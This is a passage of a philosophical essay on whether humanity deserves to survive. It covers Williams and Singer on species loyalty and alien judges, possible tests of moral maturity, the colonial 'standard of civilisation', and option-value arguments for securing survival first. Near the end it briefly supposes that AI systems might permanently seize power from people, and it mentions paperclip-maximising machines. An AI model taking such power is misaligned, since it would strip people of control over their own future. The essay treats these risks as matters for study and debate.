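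Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu reply that this argument works only against negative utilitarians. Singer has never been one, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also counted happiness to want the planet destroyed. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes these replies and defends Williams. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who says he would not torture one small child to death to make everyone happy. Grau suspects that a sane and decent person who felt all the world's pain would find it too much to bear, even if he also felt all its joy.

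Grau may be right about how such an observer would feel, but that is a poor guide to whether the world is worth having. A nurse who felt the pain of every patient in her hospital would want it to stop immediately, by any means. The patients, most of whom expect to be home within a week, would be horrified if she got her way. An observer who added up the happiness and suffering would be more reliable, but someone would first have to tell him how much a chicken's misery counts against a person's contentment. Total utilitarians, prioritarians and negative utilitarians would each give him different instructions, and although he could follow any of them perfectly, he couldn't tell us which to choose.

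Williams also thinks people don't need an observer in order to care about animals. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "humane" partly in terms of compassion for "the lower animals", and people already have reasons to extend their sympathies. On this view, a woman who can't bear to think about slaughterhouses is still judging from the human point of view, and using one of the better parts of it.

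### Visitors from elsewhere

No animal on Earth can argue with us about how we live, so Williams imagines intelligent visitors who can. The easiest case is visitors who want to eat us. Robert Nozick suggested that if we claim the right to eat animals because we are cleverer, we must allow much cleverer visitors to eat us. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights at all. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down, because he is defending "not my right, but myself".

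Other visitors might be kind but revolting. Suppose their faces are covered in what look like writhing worms, they want to live close to us, and they gently set about making the whole world more disgusting by human standards. Even if disgust isn't a moral objection, people might well refuse to live with them, for reasons the visitors couldn't share.

The benevolent managers are harder to refuse. They are reasonable and moderately good-looking, and they have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence, or too much pride in one's species, leads to conflict. So they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our other peculiarities as necessary. Williams expects human beings to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters' slogan would be something like "Defend humanity", and he thinks this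 would be a genuine ethical appeal, like a small nation's appeal to its members to defend their way of life. People already have this loyalty to their species, but they seldom need to mention it because no other creature they meet could claim a rival loyalty to its own species.

Some collaborators might say that the correct moral principles are those any rational being could accept. Williams replies that such principles might require only that humans and visitors leave each other alone. But if the two species have to live together, and human peculiarities cause injustice according to their shared principles, these collaborators must agree that the peculiarities should be eliminated.

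Finally, Williams imagines fair-minded, farsighted visitors who know our history well and conclude that our prejudices can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are removed. Collaborators might not agree, but if they hesitated, Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that their hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

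Williams asks this question to show where people may end up if they promise to give up every attachment that an impartial judge wouldn't endorse, not to show that humans are better than the visitors. Such people might have to help remove their own species, and they would have no objection left that they could trust. A mother at her son's trial can believe he is guilty and still be on his side. Similarly, people who haven't made that promise can refuse to help without first proving that humanity deserves to survive.

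Williams also warns against wanting to justify everything in human life "before a higher court". People who think they have succeeded are deceiving themselves, and those who realise they will always fail may come to hate humanity. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, reply that wanting to improve ourselves needn't mean hating what we are now. A man may give up drinking because he thinks his life is worth looking after. Williams's warning is therefore most convincing against conditions of moral worth that real human beings could never meet. A condition that only required people to stop keeping hens in cages wouldn't drive anyone to self-contempt.

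### Species and race

In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer answers Williams's question by saying he is "on the side that does what is right", and he compares loyalty to one's species with loyalty to one's tribe, country or race. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find no alternative to removing us, but if one did, he would accept the verdict.

The economist Tyler Cowen put the case to Singer again in an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2023). Singer said he would side with wise aliens who gave full weight to human interests and still concluded that a better world required us to go, provided their calculations were right. Cowen then asked about aliens who were merely happier than we are, with less stress and depression, and said he would side with the humans. Singer still chose the aliens, adding, "this is not about a football team." But he admitted that he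 might not know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness.

Williams's story was meant to make collaboration look absurd, so it has little force against someone who calmly accepts collaborating. Grau thinks the two sides have different philosophical temperaments, and he doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile them. Williams found something "altogether crazy" in the idea of policing nature to stop animals hurting one another, while his former student Jeff McMahan has written that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out.

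Savulescu argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on which creatures can interbreed or on how their chromosomes are arranged. He asks us to imagine that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still call them human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. This is a good answer, but it allows outsiders to become human. If silicon neighbours count as human because they have always lived among us, visitors who settled here and raised their children alongside ours might eventually count too.

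*Eating Meat and Eating People* (Diamond, 1978) attacked the argument about capacities long before Williams's lecture. Singer and the philosopher Tom Regan had argued that if animals' inability to speak justified treating them badly, it would also justify treating some people with brain damage badly. Diamond thinks this misunderstands how people are related to one another. We don't eat our dead, even when they die in accidents and the meat would be good to eat, and a corpse has no capacities that could explain this. The idea that people aren't food is part of what we mean by a human being. Diamond also thinks that people can come to see animals as fellow creatures, which supports Williams's claim that concern for animals grows out of human life.

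Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, also doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, but he thinks most people are what he calls modal personists rather than speciesists. They believe a creature matters more if it is a person or could have been one. This would explain why people give special weight to a human being born with severe brain damage. But it would give them no reason to prefer humans to Williams's visitors, who are already persons.

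Savulescu's other objection is to Williams's view that people have a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from what already motivates them. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care, and he says that on Williams's view parents who didn't love their children would have no reason to look after them. Grau answers that Williams's account is less crude than this, because a cold father may have loyalties, habits of feeling and powers of imagination that could lead him to care. Grau adds that if reasons can exist independently of our attachments, we might have such a reason to care about humanity.

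That is possible, though someone would still have to explain why being human provides such a reason. The dispute also affects what a verdict on humanity could be. If Savulescu is right, the visitors might be correct that humanity should end even if no human could be persuaded of it, whereas on Williams's view their verdict gives us a reason only if we could reach it from something we already care about.

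### How much the loyalty is worth

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu later tested this loyalty by changing who is in the burning building. Hardly anyone would send every fire engine in the city to save people who were permanently unconscious. If one room held a permanently unconscious human and another held a kindly extraterrestrial with all the mental abilities of a person, they think we would have to save the extraterrestrial. But if the human were a person too, they think we might be allowed to choose the human. They suggest that humans' long history of developing their abilities together might justify this preference. On their account, such loyalty is weak, and it counts only once we have given every person, human or not, what persons are owed.

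In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his years as Williams's student, McMahan usefully distinguishes helping from harming. A father has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger. But his reason not to kill the stranger is nearly as strong as his reason not to kill his child. McMahan also thinks that sharing a species is a weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. He concludes that Williams's argument does little to justify eating meat.

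McMahan's distinction also weakens the story about the judges. Suppose the visitors planned to wipe out another intelligent species because its prejudices couldn't be reformed. We would object just as strongly, though we have no loyalty to that species. We can therefore resist our own removal on the principle that nobody may kill innocent persons to improve the world, which would protect the visitors too. This is a third option besides species loyalty and collaboration. The visitors might have considered the principle and rejected it, in which case the two sides would disagree about morality itself and no third party would have special authority to settle the matter. But the resisters would still have a moral reason to fight, beyond loyalty to their own side.

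Loyalty becomes more important if the visitors use no force. Suppose they only ask us to stop having children and leave them the Earth, and promise to look after the last generation in comfort. A rule against killing gives us no reason to refuse. We would need a reason to want human beings in particular to continue. Loyalty to humanity could be one, but if Pugh and colleagues are right that it is weak, the visitors might offer enough to outweigh it. The bias Cohen describes in favour of existing value could strengthen the case for refusing, but only to a limited extent.

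### Guilty by human standards

Williams is right that no neutral judge could assess humanity. Any visitor wise enough to judge us would bring its own values, and we would have to use ours to decide whether it was wise. This rules out a neutral verdict in humanity's favour as well as one against it. People who say humanity has earned its place by producing Bach and the smallpox vaccine rely on such a verdict, and so do people who say it has forfeited its place by running factory farms.

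Critics can judge humanity by human standards, without a judge from outside. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that even people who take the animals' side do so from a human point of view. Misanthropic philosophers such as Cooper condemn cruelty, greed and wilful ignorance, which nearly everyone considers vices. People who call it inhumane to castrate a piglet without pain relief are applying a standard that Williams says belongs to the human outlook. Williams thought there were "many things to loathe about human beings", but denied that their sense of themselves as a species was one of them.

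People who judge their own species have an interest in the result. They may excuse things they would condemn in anyone else, or condemn humanity because it makes them feel superior to their neighbours. But people judge their own families and countries despite these biases, and sometimes do it well. A German born in 1950 could use standards she had learned from other Germans to condemn what her parents' generation had done, and she didn't need a judge from outside humanity to know that she was right.

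Some worth conditions don't require a judge, because humanity's survival could be bad even if nobody judged it to be. Williams's argument is stronger against the idea that humanity must justify its existence to someone. When May asks for such a justification, we can fairly ask who is entitled to demand it. Someone speaking for the animals we harm might reasonably demand that we stop harming them, but demanding that we stop existing would require a further argument.

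### Assessing and executing

A magistrate who finds a man guilty doesn't give the people in the gallery permission to hang him. Williams notices a similar gap between judging and acting for the ideal observer, who can watch but "can't do anything". Even if the observer knew which state of the world would be better, we would still have to work out what each of us should do.

Acting on a verdict also requires far more confidence than reaching one. Singer told Cowen that when people can't trust their calculations, it may be better for them to follow accepted rules than to aim directly at the best result. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, who Singer thought was too sure of himself and who allegedly broke the rule against stealing his clients' money. Singer's imagined aliens don't have this problem, because in the story they are wise and their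 calculations are correct. No human has ever been in that position. Anyone who concluded that humanity should not survive would also have to remember that people who felt sure that killing would improve the world committed many of humanity's worst crimes.

A guilty verdict wouldn't oblige the condemned to cooperate, either. Thomas Hobbes thought that a man lawfully sentenced to death may still fight his executioners, because nobody can be bound to let himself be killed. Stirner made a similar point about the tiger without mentioning law. So even if Williams's fair-minded visitors were right about us and somehow entitled to remove us, it wouldn't follow that we had to let them.

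## What moral maturity or wisdom could mean as a test

People can evaluate humanity by human standards without an outside judge, but they have to say which standards they mean. Writers on extinction risk often complain that humanity lacks wisdom or maturity. The people who popularized this language weren't proposing a test, though it can sound like one.

### Power and wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan helped discover that a nuclear war could darken and freeze the Earth. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he wrote that people had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined that on many planets a species discovers science, soon learns how to destroy itself, and then either agrees on limits or dies out. In his last book, he wondered whether humanity was grown-up enough for the products of science. He asked whether it would be wise to give a toddler a handgun, though one reason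 to take a gun away from a toddler is to keep the toddler alive.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" it needs to avoid irreparable mistakes. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent who risks the rest of his life for the sake of the next few hours. If we shrink humanity's possible lifespan to one person's, a four-year election cycle lasts about four hours.

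Ord defines civilisational virtues as traits of humanity as a whole, across all generations, that help it to flourish (quoted in Sandberg, 2025, *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*). They include prudence, patience and self-discipline. Ord suggests that cruelty to animals and damage to the environment may reveal a lack of compassion and stewardship. He leaves open whether these virtues matter in themselves or are only a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses.

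Neither Sagan nor Ord treats wisdom as something humanity needs in order to deserve survival. In a 2019 talk, Ord listed five reasons to protect humanity's future, and one of them was that gambling with it shows a shocking lack of patience, prudence and wisdom. So he treats the lack of wisdom as a reason to take more care of humanity. Bostrom likewise wants to protect humanity's potential without requiring humanity to deserve it first. Someone can want humanity to become wiser before it takes on serious dangers without thinking that an unwise humanity deserves to die out.

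A civilisation could have the virtues that keep it alive and still lack moral maturity. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them. A slave-owning empire could govern its technologies that carefully. So anyone who wants survival to depend on wisdom has to add a moral standard that Sagan and Ord didn't need.

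### Four criteria

There are at least four things that such a standard could measure.

- *Conduct* is how a society treats those who can't defend themselves, including weak or poor people, animals and people not yet born.
- *Understanding* is how close its moral beliefs are to the truth.
- *Capacity* is how well it notices its moral mistakes and corrects them.
- *Safeguards* are the institutions that stop its worst members from doing great harm.

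Conduct is the easiest to measure. We can count the hens in cages, the children who die of diseases that are cheap to prevent, and the tonnes of carbon left in the air for future generations. But a country can improve its figures by moving the harm elsewhere, for example by banning cages and then importing eggs from caged hens. It may also behave well only because it is too poor or weak to do otherwise, just as a village may have no slaughterhouse only because it can't afford one yet.

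Evidence of understanding would come from what people teach their children, the assumptions behind their laws, and which of their beliefs survive informed criticism. Agreement between groups that reasoned independently would count for more than agreement within one group. The obvious way to cheat is to learn the right answers without acting on them, as many people do when they tell pollsters that animal suffering matters and then buy the cheapest chicken. A government could also indoctrinate its citizens into nearly perfect agreement on true moral beliefs. They would score well but might not understand why the beliefs were true.

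To assess capacity, we would look at how a society has dealt with its past mistakes, including how many years passed between the first complaint and the reform, and whether critics were safe while they complained. Sandberg describes how people became more concerned about the environment as scientists noticed dangers, activists publicised them, and governments argued about them and eventually signed treaties such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. A government could improve its score by apologising for crimes committed generations ago, which requires almost no sacrifice, while imprisoning people who complain about its current crimes.

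Capacity also isn't entirely separate from understanding. A society that changes its mind every thirty years might be correcting its mistakes or merely following fashion, and we can't tell which without some idea of the truth. But we can look for signs that it changed its mind for good reasons, for example because it listened to the people it had harmed.

Safeguards are strong if courts convict powerful people, defeated presidents leave office and no single person can start a nuclear war. They are easy to fake. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press, but Stalin's police shot hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years. Effective safeguards can also be terribly oppressive, since a police state might prevent nearly every private crime. Bostrom calls a world with a single highest decision-maker a "singleton", and Sandberg points out that such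 a world might control dangerous technology well and still be thoroughly vicious.

The right test depends on whether humanity must deserve to survive or its survival only has to be good. If humanity must deserve to survive, the test should look mainly at how people have acted and whether they understood enough to be blamed for it. If survival only has to be good, humanity's capacities and safeguards may predict its future better than its past conduct does. A cruel society that is quickly correcting itself could do badly on the first test and well on the second.

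### A slave-trading power around 1780

Ord asks whether people today might be in the middle of a moral catastrophe, as citizens of slaveholding societies were. Britain around 1780 is a good case for testing the four criteria. In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried well over half a million captive Africans across the Atlantic, more than the ships of any other country.

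Britain plainly fails a test of conduct. In 1781, the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives into the sea, and the ship's owners claimed insurance on them. English judges treated the case as a dispute about lost cargo, and nobody stood trial for murder.

The *Zong* case also shows how bad the safeguards were. Britain's juries, elected House of Commons and fairly free press mainly protected property owners from the king and from one another. They did almost nothing for a woman cutting sugar cane in Jamaica, who was legally property. Yet Britain might have passed a test that only checked whether such institutions existed.

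The result of a test of moral understanding depends on whose beliefs we count. The preacher John Wesley published an attack on slavery in 1774. In a passage from the 1780s, reprinted in Theories of Race's *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder called slave-takers "monsters" and "stealers of men". But Mensch (2024) records in *Kant's Four Examples* that in 1788 Kant sided with Tobin, who defended slavery, against the abolitionist Ramsay. So one of the greatest moral philosophers got slavery wrong even though the right answer was in print for anyone who could afford the books.

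Capacity is the hardest to judge, because most of the evidence came later. In 1780, an optimist could have pointed to a few pamphlets, Quaker objections and a 1772 court ruling that a master couldn't force an enslaved man to leave England. A national campaign began only in 1787, when twelve men started one in a London printing shop. Parliament voted against abolishing the trade in 1791, abolished it in 1807, and ended slavery in most of the empire in the 1830s. It paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved.

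This reform came partly from inside the society that had committed the wrong, but also from the victims. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy, published a widely read autobiography in 1789, and a huge uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery couldn't last. A judge who looked only at the moral character of the British ruling class would have missed much of what made Britain capable of change.

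Suppose someone in 1780 had decided whether Britain should have a future by looking only at its conduct. The judgement would have been correct about that conduct but wrong as a prediction, at least about slavery. Britain's later reform doesn't show that wicked societies generally reform if we wait. Rome kept slaves for centuries and never produced an abolition movement. Sagan said that the scholars of ancient Alexandria questioned whether the stars were permanent but not whether slavery was just.

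A judge who looked only at conduct might have rated Rome in the year 100 and Britain in 1780 equally badly, since both bought and sold people. If ten societies do this and three of them will reform within sixty years, failing all ten condemns the three reformers, but a judge who passes them all approves seven societies that will continue the trade. Looking more carefully at that year's conduct wouldn't help the judge tell them apart.

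Looking at capacity would help, but only somewhat. Sandberg cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. In 1780, nobody could have known that campaigners would print a diagram of a packed slave ship and hang it in homes across the country. A judge could only have looked for conditions in which new ideas might spread, such as cheap printing and the freedom to hold meetings.

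A society can correct one enormous wrong without becoming mature in general, so testing Britain again in 1840 would also have given an odd result. By then it had freed its slaves and was using its navy to stop other countries' slave ships, but it was also fighting China to protect the opium trade.

None of this excuses what Britain was doing in 1780. The people on the *Zong* gained nothing from a law that Parliament passed 26 years later. Britain's conduct at a single date justified demanding that the trade stop immediately, but it couldn't settle whether the society that ran the trade should continue to exist, because that depended on what the society would do next.

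### Writing and marking the test

If humanity is morally immature, so are the people who would write the test. A test written by respectable Londoners in 1780 might have covered religious toleration and the treatment of debtors but left out the slave trade. Ord notes that most people didn't think of environmental destruction as an ethical issue until the 1960s, and that animal welfare became a central concern in the West only late in the twentieth century. A test written today would probably have similar gaps, and its writers couldn't find them by rereading it.

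Beginners can sometimes recognise an expert. A bad chess player who keeps losing knows that his opponent is better. Morality doesn't provide such clear results, but immature judges can at least notice their own inconsistency. Britons who sang that they would never be slaves could have asked why other people should be. Because such judges are better at finding failures than at confirming success, they could reasonably say that humanity hasn't yet reached moral maturity, but if they said that it had, we should suspect that they had overlooked something.

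Disagreement about moral truth is a further problem, especially for the criterion of understanding. A total utilitarian might mark humanity down for leaving habitable planets empty, while a negative utilitarian might mark it down for settling them. A Thomist would object if everyone stopped having children, but Benatar would approve. Even the treatment of wild animals is disputed. If Tomasik is right that most wild animals have bad lives, clearing a forest would improve humanity's score.

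One solution is to test only for things that nearly every moral theory condemns. This would leave out most of the hard questions, but humanity would still do badly. Total utilitarians, Thomists and misanthropes can all agree that nobody should castrate piglets without pain relief to save a little money. Such a minimal test would measure decency rather than wisdom, and it would not cover many of the choices that matter most in the long run, such as what kinds of minds to create. MacAskill and Ord hope that people will settle those during the long reflection, a proposed period of safety before any irreversible steps. Sandberg observes that humanity needs some virtue before then to reach safety at all.

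A test would also need a pass mark. Dahlhausen demands a global Gini coefficient below about 0.25, but it would be hard to explain why a world at 0.24 was so much more worth saving than one at 0.26. Any cut-off for cages, prisons or false beliefs has the same problem.

A standard can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. Nobody becomes an adult at one exact moment, yet most countries let people vote at eighteen. This arbitrary line is acceptable because its mistakes are small and temporary, as when a thoughtful girl of seventeen has to wait a few months to vote. But if humanity narrowly failed a test that decided its survival, it could never take the test again. An imprecise standard of maturity is therefore much better suited to deciding how much to spend on moral reform, or whether to postpone settling other stars, than to deciding whether humanity should continue.

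### One mark for eight billion people

Suppose we could score every person's moral conduct from 0 to 100. In one world, everyone scores 60. In another, nine-tenths of the people score 66 and the rest score 6. The average is 60 in both, but the second world is far more dangerous than the first if the low scorers command the armies, and may be safer if they are mostly in prison. An average leaves out the distribution of power, which safeguards are supposed to control.

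Adding up the virtues of individuals may be the wrong way to judge humanity. Philosophers who write about collective virtue distinguish summative accounts, on which a group is honest if most of its members are, from accounts on which honesty can belong to the group itself. Sandberg's best example of group virtue is science. Individual researchers can be vain, biased and eager to prove their rivals wrong, but the scientific community can still make progress because other people check their results. A group can also do worse than its members. Billions of people with ordinary intentions together cause climate change, which none of them wants and none could cause alone.

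It is less clear whether good results are enough for virtue. Markets can make a country prosperous even if every trader cares only about profit. According to Sandberg, one account of group virtue would call such a market virtuous because it reliably does good, but the philosopher Miranda Fricker would not, because she requires the members to commit to a good end for its own sake. Sandberg raises the same question about peace. Two countries may avoid war because they settle disputes fairly, or because each could destroy the other within an hour.

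The difference matters to someone who asks what humanity deserves, because people deserve hardly any moral credit for a peace that rests on terror, even if it lasts for centuries.

Some people would deny that humanity has a character. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade thought that an individual was a free agent but that the species was "the offspring of necessity". If the behaviour of billions of people follows general laws, as the pressure of a gas does, it makes little sense to praise or blame humanity for it. Sandberg replies that small groups sometimes change the behaviour of the whole. His example is the 1944 meeting at Bretton Woods, which created the International Monetary Fund. The twelve men in the London printing shop are an equally good example.

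He accepts, though, that humanity barely counts as an agent yet, even if governments sometimes act together, as they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. So it may be premature to say that humanity has failed a test of character. A crowd that tramples someone in a narrow street has done something terrible, but calling the crowd immature doesn't explain much, and it would be more useful to ask who designed the exits.

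### The "standard of civilisation"

In the nineteenth century, European lawyers applied a test of collective worth to real societies. They held that only "civilised" states were full members of international society, entitled to have others respect their laws and territory. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody ever codified the criteria. In general, a country counted as civilised if its form of government resembled those common in Europe at the time. The test kept outsiders from full membership and served to justify colonialism.

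The Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into three concentric zones, "civilised", "barbarous" and "savage". *Standard of civilisation* recounts that he thought it nonsense to talk of recognising Muslim states and defended the French conquest of Algeria as permissible under international law. Most of his colleagues believed that other nations could gradually become civilised, but this also meant that European governments could decide how long those nations had to wait.

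Japan learned how to pass such a test. During its war with China in 1894 and 1895, Japanese lawyers and politicians claimed that their country scrupulously followed the laws of war and that China barbarously violated them. Japanese soldiers massacred civilians at Port Arthur during the same war, but Japan still became a full member of international society shortly afterwards. Foreign consuls in China continued to try their own citizens until 1943.

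The standard lost its official role after 1945, when the right of self-determination opened membership to nearly every people, though the statute of the International Court of Justice still refers to principles of law "recognized by civilized nations". E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* argues that international society always has a civilisational standard, and that only its character changes. This may be too sweeping, since a rule against genocide isn't objectionable merely because some governments break it. But the argument is a good reason to examine any claim to have a test without the old faults.

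Because the criteria were unwritten, the examiners could change them whenever they liked. A written list would solve that problem but not three worse ones: the examiners treated their own habits as the correct answers, never had to take the test themselves, and profited when others failed. King Leopold II of Belgium won recognition for his colony in the Congo partly by promising to suppress the slave trade, and his agents then forced the people living there to collect rubber under threat of mutilation and death.

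### Kant on Tahiti

Kant's remark about the happy sheep of Tahiti comes from his review of the second part of Herder's book on the history of humanity. *On the Value of Happiness* (Sikka, 2020) dates the review to November 1785. Herder held that each person carries the measure of his own happiness within him, and that Providence prefers the easy happiness of individuals to the grand purposes of states. Kant answered by imagining that Tahitians lived in peaceful idleness for thousands of centuries without meeting a more "civilised" nation. He doubted that anyone could then explain "why they should exist at all".

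On a charitable reading, Kant meant only that pleasure can't give human life its point, which would be equally true of a rich merchant in his own city, Königsberg. He didn't say that anyone should remove the Tahitians, and doubting that a life has a purpose is very different from denying that the person has a right to it. Like the perfectionists, he wanted people to develop their abilities, and he thought they acquired moral worth by doing their duty.

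But Kant kept choosing similar examples. Mensch finds four in works he published between 1785 and 1790, besides a line in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) about South Sea islanders who let their talents rust. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant says it isn't easy to explain why human beings have to exist if one thinks of the inhabitants of Australia or Tierra del Fuego. Mensch concludes that he regularly used racist portraits of non-Europeans to teach Europeans the value of hard work. She also mentions scholars who believe his published views on colonialism changed around 1795.

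Kant had never seen Tahiti and relied on travel books. The people he thought idle had chiefs, wars, temples and expert sailors. One of them, the priest and navigator Tupaia, joined Captain Cook's ship in 1769 and helped draw a chart of dozens of islands across the Pacific. Over the next few decades, diseases brought by European visitors, whom Kant considered more civilised, killed most of the island's people.

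### Would a modern criterion be any better?

A test that judges conduct only by the harm it does avoids Kant's mistake. A man who spends his life fishing, eating and lying in the sun may have wasted his talents, but he has wronged nobody, and people in another country have no reason to complain. A test of moral understanding, or one that rewards art and science, is much riskier, because people tend to think that a society understands morality if it agrees with them, and that it has achieved a lot if it has produced what they admire.

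A test for humanity as a whole also has no outsiders to exclude, but in practice someone would have to assess humanity by looking at particular countries. Sandberg warns that writers who speak of "Civilization" in the singular usually put their own society at the top. A test based on harm to animals would probably place rich countries near the bottom, since industrial farming is worst there, but people from those countries would probably write the test. A committee in London, for example, might list eating dogs as a harm but omit the billion chickens a year that British farmers raise in sheds.

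Even a good moral test is dangerous if the people who apply it gain power over those who fail. Fascist Italy cited slavery in Ethiopia as one of its reasons for invading in 1935. Slavery did exist there, and it was wrong, but the Italians then used poison gas on the people they said they were civilising.

A moral test is much safer when people apply it to themselves and accept the consequences of failing it. In 1776, the Quakers of Philadelphia told their members to free their slaves or leave the community, years before they petitioned Congress to act against everyone else's slave trade.

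## Surviving first and judging later

If we can't tell whether humanity's future will be good, we could make sure humanity survives and leave the judgment to people who know more. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value. A woman who is unsure whether to sell the family farm may likewise keep it, because she can sell it later but might never be able to buy it back.

### The option value argument

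Applied to extinction, the argument runs as follows.

1. We don't know whether humanity's future will be good or bad.
2. Nobody can undo extinction.
3. If humanity survives, later generations will know more than we do about whether it should continue, and they will still be able to stop.
4. So we should secure humanity's survival first.

In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019), Rozendal traces the argument to Bostrom and MacAskill. Bostrom wrote that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". MacAskill wrote that if humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population. The second premise needs a small qualification, since another species might build a civilisation in our place,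 but nobody could choose that outcome after learning that extinction had been a mistake.

In the earlier example, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of a future worth +10 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth -30, so its survival has an expected value of -2. If later generations could recognise every terrible future and stop it before it did any harm, the -30 would become zero and the expected value would rise to +7, so even a pessimist should want humanity to survive.

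The argument suits people who think survival is good only if the future goes well, because they can keep that condition and judge later whether it has been met. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks humanity deserves to end for what it has already done, since waiting won't change the past.

### Ten thousand years of philosophy

The long reflection is a proposal to build an institution around this argument. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea, mostly from interviews with MacAskill. He starts from the fact that clever and conscientious people have been confident in terrible moral views. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people could have good things only if others were slaves. MacAskill expects that we are making equally bad mistakes.

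He proposes that people first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and perhaps end poverty and other urgent problems along the way. Then they would build a society that keeps as many options open as possible, in which perhaps ten billion people spend ten thousand years debating what is valuable. They wouldn't settle other stars until they had finished. In another interview he suggested a million years. He compares this to thinking for at least a few minutes before choosing a career. Whether the wait is long depends on how long we expect humanity to last. If it lasts a billion years, ten thousand years is the same share of that time as about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years is the same share as about a month.

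During the wait, people would improve things that are useful on almost any moral view, such as their intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. MacAskill would let AI systems offer arguments, and perhaps create new experiences that teach people about morality, but he would leave the judgements to human beings, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

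MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with so much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. They could still compromise, for example by giving part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and large parts to pure bliss. He also considers dividing the universe equally at the start, which would give each of ten billion people perhaps a thousand galaxies to use or trade. But if there is a correct view, many owners might fail to find it.

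In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. As *What is existential security* recounts, humanity must first reach "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then undertake the long reflection, and only then set out to achieve its potential. The order matters because even a small risk per century adds up. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have about one chance in 83 million of lasting ten thousand years. At one in a thousand per century, its chance would be about 90 per cent over the same period, but only about one in 22,000 over a million years.

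### Who would be left to stop?

An option is worth having only if someone will be able and willing to use it. Rozendal therefore asks whether future people could change course if they wanted to, and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. They would stop a bad future only if both are true. But people so powerful, well coordinated and concerned for others probably wouldn't have let the future become terrible. In most of the futures that worry us, people are powerful but unwise, or can't agree.

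*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a widely read post on an effective altruism forum, makes the same objection. If the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and agree to stop, it asks, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" The post also quotes earlier critics. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could today. Lukas Gloor considers people who suspect that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If they focus on preventing extinction and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, he argues, humanity will act on that suspicion "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful altruists are already in charge.

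In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni discusses s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. He says that in such futures, as in extinction, ordinary human values have usually lost control. AI systems may have permanently taken power from people, or people may have spread to other star systems before agreeing on anything. The victims probably couldn't stop the suffering either, just as today's caged hens have no vote on the egg industry, though they have the strongest reason to end it.

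Even careful reflection might have terrible results. One commenter on the forum post feared that thoughtful people might still accept vast suffering for the sake of vast happiness, or punish outsiders and heretics severely. The commenter added that it wouldn't be reassuring if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

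### How much of the harm could people prevent?

Suppose people halt a share r of the terrible futures before any harm occurs, so that each halted future is worth zero instead of -30. The expected value of survival is then 7 - 9(1 - r), which is positive only if r is more than two-ninths, or about 22 per cent.

That may not sound like much to ask, but r would have to be higher if people acted late. Britain did end slavery in most of its empire, but the harm continued for about fifty years after the first national campaign against the slave trade. People also seldom notice a catastrophe before it starts. If they halted terrible futures only after a third of the harm had been done, each would be worth -10, and r would have to be more than a third. They might also stop the wrong futures. Rozendal points out that a small, ambitious group could end humanity when things were going extremely well.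 If one good future in ten ended early and was worth nothing, r would have to be more than 30 per cent, even if people always halted the bad ones in time.

However, people who can halt a terrible future will usually have a better choice than dying out. They can close the farms, free the prisoners and carry on. If every future they rescued became as good as the good one, r would only have to exceed one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. The option to reform is therefore the main one worth preserving, and the option to go extinct adds very little to it.

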